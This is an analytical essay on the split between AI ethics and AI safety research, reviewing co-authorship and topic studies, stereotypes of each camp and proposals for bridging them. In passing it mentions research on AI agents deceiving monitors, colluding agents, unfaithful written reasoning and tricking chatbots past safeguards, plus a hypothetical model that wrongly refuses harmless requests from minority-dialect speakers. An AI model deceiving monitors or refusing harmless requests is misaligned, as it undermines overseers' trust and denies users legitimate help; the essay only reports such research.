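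The comparison with religion has some basis, because several founders of AI safety did hope for immortality and a future in space. It works as a criticism of those hopes, but it helps little in judging experiments on whether AI agents deceive the people monitoring them, which a sceptic can repeat without sharing the hopes. Safety researchers complain that their critics often use such labels in place of arguments, and that colleagues have punished them socially and professionally for warning of danger in good faith. AI ethics researchers make almost the same complaint about the companies that penalised them for their warnings.

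### The stereotypes and the people they miss

These exchanges have left each community with a simple picture of the other. Bristow and colleagues present both pictures without endorsing either.

| Question | Stereotype of AI ethics | Stereotype of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main danger? | Inequality, bias and mistreatment of workers | Extinction caused by a powerful machine |
| Where does it come from? | Prejudice and unjust institutions | The difficulty of specifying human aims in code |
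| Is the excitement about AI justified? | No | Yes |
| How much control do developers have? | A great deal, so they are responsible | Some, but competition and geopolitics limit it |
| What about effective altruism? | Rejects it | Acts on it |

A person can easily give answers from both columns. Someone might think AI will soon do most paid work, blame the companies for what follows, and have no interest in effective altruism. Bristow and colleagues list many groups that fit neither column, including computer security specialists, open-source programmers, regulators and people in poorer countries. People also disagree about questions the stereotypes leave out, such as whether anyone can measure intelligence and whether companies should release their models for others to modify.

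Some researchers borrow a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls to explain how people who disagree about AI safety might still talk to one another. A concept is a general idea, such as justice, that people can agree on, while a conception is a detailed account of that idea, which they often dispute. Critics of the TESCREAL movements attack one conception of AI safety, in which superhuman AI plays a grand part in human history. A person can reject that conception without giving up the concept of AI safety.

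Bristow and colleagues worry about what political scientists call sorting, in which people's opinions on many subjects come to follow a single division. Sorting makes conflict worse because fewer people agree with the other side on anything. In 2024 they wrote that the divide between safety and ethics had not become entirely partisan. That is less true now that American liberals fear extinction from AI much more than conservatives do.

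Open hostility is rare in research papers. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had an AI model score more than 3,500 papers from the two fields, and it classed only 32 as attempts to discredit the other side. Such attempts were more common in AI ethics papers, while polite coexistence and the search for common problems were more common in safety papers. The quarrel takes place mostly in interviews, essays and social media posts, which fits Gieryn's view of boundary work as something scientists do in public.

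### Who gains from the line

Both communities describe themselves differently to different rivals, as Tyndall did. Safety researchers stress their technical skill when they argue with AI ethics researchers. When other computer scientists ask them for data, they defend reasoning about machines that do not yet exist. AI ethics researchers stress documented harm when they argue with safety researchers, but object to computer scientists' reliance on what is easy to measure. Each description is accurate, and each supports the group's claim to be the right people to consult.

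Separating safety from ethics gives safety researchers status, because a danger to everyone sounds more important, and less political, than a danger to some. It also helps them raise money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that staying out of disputes about values can protect a field's funding from political polarisation. It did protect safety work in Britain, where the AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias in 2025 but kept its work on dangerous capabilities. But researchers who keep away from AI ethics lose colleagues who know how systems fail once hospitals and police forces start using them.

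AI ethics researchers gain a reputation for independence. If safety researchers are the ones who work closely with AI companies and take their founders' money, AI ethics researchers can present themselves as speaking for the public, which helps them with foundations that want to restrain the industry. But AI ethics researchers have worked for technology companies too, and critics accused those companies of "ethics washing" (using ethics teams to improve their image) before anyone spoke of "safety-washing". Blaming safety researchers for making the industry respectable draws attention away from that history, much as the 1982 panel drew attention away from the universities.

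Both communities have also protected their autonomy by choosing who judges their work, safety researchers on their forums and AI ethics researchers in the journal issue that carried "The TESCREAL Bundle". Some people in AI ethics refuse to cooperate with safety researchers. Others would cooperate if safety researchers first admitted that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. A safety researcher could admit this without giving up any claim about the risk.

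## What the divide has done to research priorities

If boundary work keeps safety and ethics researchers apart, we would expect them to write few papers together and to neglect problems that lie between their fields. Two teams have looked for these signs in published research. The groups mostly work separately and on different problems, though the separation is weaker than the most striking figures suggest. Neither team has shown that the quarrel caused the separation.

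### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship at twelve computer science conferences from 2020 to 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers whose main subject was neither field, which left 6,442. Of these, 44.6 percent matched only safety terms, 45.9 percent matched only ethics terms, and 9.5 percent matched both.

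These categories are broader than the two communities in the dispute. The safety terms include "explainability", "honesty" and "testing", so a paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could count as safety research. The ethics terms include "copyright" and "deepfakes". A paper can also be classed as mixed because of a single incidental word.

The main result is that 83.1 percent of the links between co-authors joined two people from the same field, a measure called homophily. About 47 percent of links joined two safety authors, 36 percent joined two ethics authors, and 17 percent joined one of each. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about 51 percent of links would have joined authors from the same field.

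Part of that difference comes from how Roytburg and Miller labelled authors. They scored each author by pooling the terms in that author's papers, so a safety paper written by two people pushes both their scores towards safety and makes them look alike. Someone whose papers are all pure safety cannot have written with someone whose papers are all pure ethics, because their joint paper would have to be both. The 17 links that cross the divide must therefore involve people with mixed records whom the calculation placed on one side or the other. This contradicts Roytburg and Miller's statement that over four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused" on one field.

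The study checked this result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also breaks the built-in connection between co-authors' scores, so the check can't show how much of the 83.1 percent that connection explains. A fairer test would take each pair of co-authors and label each person using only papers the two did not write together.

The network leaves out authors with only one paper, who make up more than three-quarters of the total. Of the 4,564 who remain, 51 percent have mixed records, meaning that they used the vocabulary of both fields. Authors do specialise, because if papers were assigned to them at random, about 59 percent of those with two papers would have mixed records, and the share would be higher for those with more.

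Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that share an author. This measure isn't circular, because they label papers by their text and link them by their authors. Homophily falls to 71.2 percent in this network. Links from safety papers led to ethics papers slightly more often than to other safety papers, which is hard to reconcile with the word "schism".

### How far apart the authors are

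Two people who have written together are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author are two steps apart. The table shows what proportion of pairs can be connected in a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent connect within five steps, compared with the 21.5 percent that Roytburg and Miller expected by chance. But the figure is even lower for pairs of ethics authors, at 15.0 percent. Safety authors seem to form a dense network and ethics authors a loose one, so a safety author would be far from many ethics authors even if nobody kept the fields apart. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field is too small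 to distinguish from chance.

The abstract also states that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but the table behind this claim covers authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups, but when the group labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4 percent. Almost any way of dividing these authors into two groups would therefore make a few prolific people look essential to connecting them.

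Roytburg and Miller call the connections fragile because the top 1 percent of authors carry no paths once the 100 best-connected people are removed. But 1 percent of the 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, fewer than the 100 removed, and the same thing happens with shuffled labels. After they removed 200 people, the top 5 percent still carried 50.8 percent of the paths, slightly more than in the shuffled network.

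### What each field studies

In March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from two conferences, FAccT and AIES, from 2018 onwards. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they combined 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 by researchers at 35 organisations, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND, and by some individuals. One of the pair read every title and abstract and labelled the risks and remedies.

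Ethics papers most often covered discrimination and toxic content. They were almost the only papers to cover software that manages workers, unequal environmental damage, and people's inability to challenge an automated decision. Safety papers most often covered badly specified systems, including poor modelling choices and faulty benchmarks. They were almost the only papers to cover systems that improve themselves, agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

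Ethics and safety researchers also favor different remedies. Ethics researchers often consult the people a system affects, which safety researchers hardly ever do. Safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning and trace the circuits inside it, while ethics researchers mostly use older and simpler tools.

Both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but they often want different things from the same subject.

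| Shared concern | Emphasis in ethics papers | Emphasis in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| How a model reaches its decisions | Explanations that people can understand and act on | Ways to monitor and control the model |
| Benchmarks and reproducibility | Whether outcomes are fair | Capability, robustness and misuse |
| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm | Reliability throughout a system's life |
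| Training data | Where it came from, copyright and abusive content | What the model learns and memorises from it |
| Conditions that change after training | Whether the system stays fair | Whether the system keeps working |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose ethics papers by conference and safety papers largely by employer, which affects this comparison. A study of how to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards counts as ethics if it appeared at FAccT, so some of the overlap may be safety research published at an ethics venue. The differences may partly reflect what conferences accept versus what company laboratories fund.

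They also converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how closely the lists from the two fields matched each year. The fields have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers' use of AI writing tools may be making all papers sound similar. Both fields now also write about chatbots, which would bring their vocabularies together even if their aims had not changed.

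The 383 older papers came from *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review that challenges the usual picture of safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases up to November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and sorted the papers they kept into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted inputs that make a classifier fail. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers about malevolent superintelligence. *AI Safety for Everyone* concludes that treating safety as a matter of extinction excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and gives people who doubt that danger a reason to resist safety measures.

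The search behind *AI Safety for Everyone* was bound to find plenty of engineering, because it looked for words beginning with "robust". It also left out LessWrong and similar forums, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The paper establishes that a large body of technical research deserves the name "safety", but it doesn't show what people who call themselves AI safety researchers mostly care about.

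### Would they work apart anyway?

Researchers usually write with people who share their training. A sociologist who interviews benefit claimants and an engineer who trains agents in simulations would seldom write a paper together, even if they admired each other's work. This difference in training could also explain why safety researchers almost never consult affected people, since few engineers learn to run interviews.

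Researchers also write papers with their colleagues. If companies employ many of the safety researchers and universities employ most of the ethics researchers, the two groups will write separately whatever they think of each other. Someone could test this by checking how often the two groups collaborate at universities that employ both.

Conferences may have a similar effect. About a fifth of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, 1,349 in all, came from FAccT and AIES. Nearly all of FAccT's papers passed the collection's filter, compared with about 7 percent of those at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Someone who spends a week each year at a specialist meeting will probably find co-authors there.

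But conference rules can themselves be boundary work. AAAI, which runs another of the twelve conferences, had a separate track for AI alignment at its 2026 meeting. Authors had to choose between that track and the main one, and reviewers considered whether a paper situated its work within alignment research. An ethics researcher who had a relevant result but knew a different literature would start at a disadvantage.

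The role of funding is harder to assess. Coefficient Giving has paid for much of AI safety, while the Ford and MacArthur foundations have supported AI ethics, and each funder's grantees tend to meet one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say money and lobbying may be the main causes of open hostility, but they did not study either.

Timing would help to separate these explanations. Roytburg and Miller pooled six years of papers into one network, so we can't see whether collaboration fell after the disputes of spring 2023. If hostility keeps people apart, collaboration should have fallen within a year or two, and by more than it did between safety researchers and, say, computer security researchers. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 suddenly cut off some safety researchers' grants for reasons unrelated to their work, so we could test the effect of funding by comparing whom they wrote papers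 with before and after.

We also need co-authorship figures for other pairs of fields, because a low rate doesn't by itself show a schism. Researchers in computer vision and in cryptography, for example, probably write together even less often. Even proof that boundary work keeps people from writing together would not show that it changed their priorities, since many choose a problem before looking for collaborators.

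### Problems that nobody owns

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that dividing the subject into near-term and long-term issues had led researchers to neglect questions that fall between the two. The labels suggest that today's systems cause today's problems and that advanced systems will cause later ones, so few people ask whether software already in use could entrench inequality for generations or permanently change what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were also neglecting how AI might affect particular industries over the next five to ten years.

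*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, from the University of Cambridge, makes a similar case for looking 5 to 15 years ahead. It draws on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict when it is new and often hard to change by the time they are obvious. Effects 5 to 15 years away might be near enough to study while there is still time to influence them.

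The evidence for this gap is mainly the judgement of people who knew the field. Prunkl and Whittlestone worked on such questions because they thought others neglected them, but they did not count papers. The gap may have narrowed since. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers often discussed "accumulative systemic risks", meaning damage that builds up gradually. This resembles the work Prunkl and Whittlestone had found missing.

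A better-documented gap concerns whose preferences an AI system should follow. Safety researchers have devised many ways to train a system on people's preferences, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that these researchers seldom work directly with the people affected. Ethics researchers often do, but they have done less to make autonomous agents act on those people's preferences. Each field has part of the method, so we would expect a divide between them to do harm here.

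The two fields also study different aspects of AI agents. Ethics papers mainly examine how people interact with an agent, while safety papers mainly examine how agents act alone or with other agents. Studying a hospital where several companies' agents negotiate with one another over patients' appointments would require both kinds of research.

### Ideas that may have arrived twice

Interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model, may be the best example of an idea with two histories. "Mechanistic interpretability" became a prominent safety topic only recently, but *AI Safety for Everyone* notes that researchers have worked on interpretability since the rise of deep learning, often under the name "explainable AI". Ethics researchers now use autoencoders, programs that compress a model's internal activity into simpler features, to look for bias. Safety researchers use them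 to look for concepts the model has learned.

The fields also have parallel methods for learning what people value. Ethics researchers ask people directly, while safety researchers often use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from behaviour, or train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Similarly, ethics researchers audit systems, and safety researchers write "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

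These examples show that the two fields' work overlaps, but not that either field unknowingly repeated the other's. A safety researcher may know the older literature well and use a new name because the method is different. Showing unknowing repetition would require finding two similar methods and checking whether the later papers cited the earlier ones, and neither study analysed citations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that fields that ignore each other may rediscover each other's ideas, but they don't document a case.

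### Earlier proposals for working together

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that part of the conflict came from careless language. They wanted researchers to replace "near-term" and "long-term" with four questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far ahead their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree. A researcher might study, for example, how today's software will affect people in fifty years, which the old labels can't describe.

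One of Prunkl and Whittlestone's examples is a misunderstanding from 2016. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superintelligence soon and so did not regard it as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superintelligence coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

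Clearer language would have helped there, but it can't settle every disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone recognised that people also disagree about whether to put the worst-off first and whether future people count as much as living ones. Because of these disagreements, two researchers could answer all four questions identically and still want to spend the money differently.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed leaving such disagreements unresolved. They borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from. Stix and Maas recommended such agreements when a decision is urgent and the underlying argument is unlikely to end soon.

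They suggested four subjects on which the two groups could make such agreements:

- how researchers should publish work that others might misuse;
- international rules on military AI, where people from both groups already cooperated;
- protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation;
- limits on systems that watch and manipulate citizens.

People can support limits on manipulation for different reasons. Some fear for privacy today, and others fear that a future government will use AI to make its own values permanent.

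Stix and Maas also argued from history that divided experts lose influence. In 2003 a public dispute between the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley made the debate over nanotechnology look crudely two-sided, and researchers in the field missed a chance to shape policy together. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, by contrast, agreed on a specific goal and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. These cases are suggestive, but a few hand-picked examples can't show that united experts usually win. The opponents of missile defence were also arguing about one kind of weapon, whereas AI ethics and AI safety cover problems ranging from hiring software to extinction.

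### Four ways of dealing with the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the fields treat each other. In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they refuse to discuss the disagreement, often by saying they only do technical work. In compartmentalised coexistence, they share a conference or committee but divide up the subjects and avoid hard questions. In critical bridging, they state where they disagree and still look for work they can do together.

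Bridging the divide could mean bringing together communities, moral outlooks or research problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for bringing together research problems, and leave the other two aside because they would require extensive sociological and anthropological research. Shared problems seem a practical place to start, since an ethics researcher and a safety researcher can design a better audit without joining the same community or agreeing about future generations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect shared work to bring the communities closer eventually, but they have not tested this.

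They acknowledge that confrontation can be useful because it can reveal assumptions that polite colleagues leave unspoken. They think it becomes harmful when people attack motives without having studied the work. They also worry that newcomers will see only the animosity and leave.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The most ambitious joint institution is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to CDAC Network, one of its affiliates, it grew out of a committee that Stuart Russell chaired from May 2024, and became a non-profit that November. SRI's *The path to safe, ethical AI* describes its first conference, in Paris in February 2025, where Hinton gave a keynote and Bengio took part. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second, in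 2026.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell are all known for warning of catastrophe, and some of the association's money comes from the Future of Life Institute, which shares that concern and published the pause letter. The institute has recommended two grants for the association's general support. Its *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists $1.85 million, and its page of the same name from July 2026 lists another $1.95 million. AI ethics researchers who distrust the institute may doubt that the association is neutral.

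Some have joined anyway, including the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, which is an affiliate. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session on human rights and AI governance at the 2026 conference. IASEAI's proceedings, published in July 2026, include papers on fairness in recommendation systems, on testing advanced models for stealth, and on a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. They also include the study in which Roytburg and Miller complained that the association's call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

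Publishing such papers side by side could mean only that the two fields coexist. Papers co-written by people from both fields would be a better sign of bridging, and anyone could count those in the proceedings.

Smaller projects start with a problem both fields need to solve. SC4AI is a series of workshops, running since 2023, on how social choice theory can help AI ethics and safety. Social choice is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and a company needs a way to do this when its users disagree about how a chatbot should behave. Established ethics conferences are also taking up problems that safety researchers study. The programme for AIES in October (AAAI, 2026) includes a paper that treats the ability to undo what an AI agent has done as a safety property. The paper applies ethics researchers' long-standing concern with redress to the agents that worry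 safety researchers.

### When bridging hides a conflict

Joint work can also hide disagreements about values. Roytburg and Miller want the fields to share benchmarks, such as a test that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. Suppose one model resists 99 percent of attacks but wrongly refuses harmless requests twice as often when they come from speakers of a minority dialect, while another resists 90 percent and treats everyone alike. Whoever sets the pass marks decides which model is better, and so whose safety matters most, but that choice would look like a technical detail.

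Roytburg and Miller also want conferences to create some events that require technical and social scientists to write together. This requirement would add links between the fields even if no one's ideas changed.

Stix and Maas saw a similar danger in their own proposal. People might agree on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", and stop discussing their differences without having adopted any policy. They therefore wanted agreements to name specific measures. But even a specific agreement can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. A hasty agreement on one policy may also end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy.

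Both fields might agree, for instance, that governments should regulate models whose weights anyone can download. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers discuss such models mainly in terms of accountability, and safety papers mainly in terms of misuse. An ethics researcher might want companies to release more of a model so that outsiders can inspect it, while a safety researcher might want them to release less so that criminals can't alter it. Their agreement that governance is weak would not help a legislator choose between these two policies.

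Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that compromise can water down regulation and that they may have undervalued confrontation. They set aside conflicts in which one side must lose. The conflict over AGI is one of these. Gebru and Torres object to AGI and think companies should build systems with narrow purposes instead, so they could not join a project to make general-purpose systems fairer and easier to control without first giving up their main demand.

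Critics of AI safety might find unexpected allies among the safety researchers who want a treaty against superintelligence. A critic who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy that excuses bad products and a researcher who thinks it would kill everyone could both want companies to stop trying to build it. They would probably disagree once they had to specify what the treaty banned.
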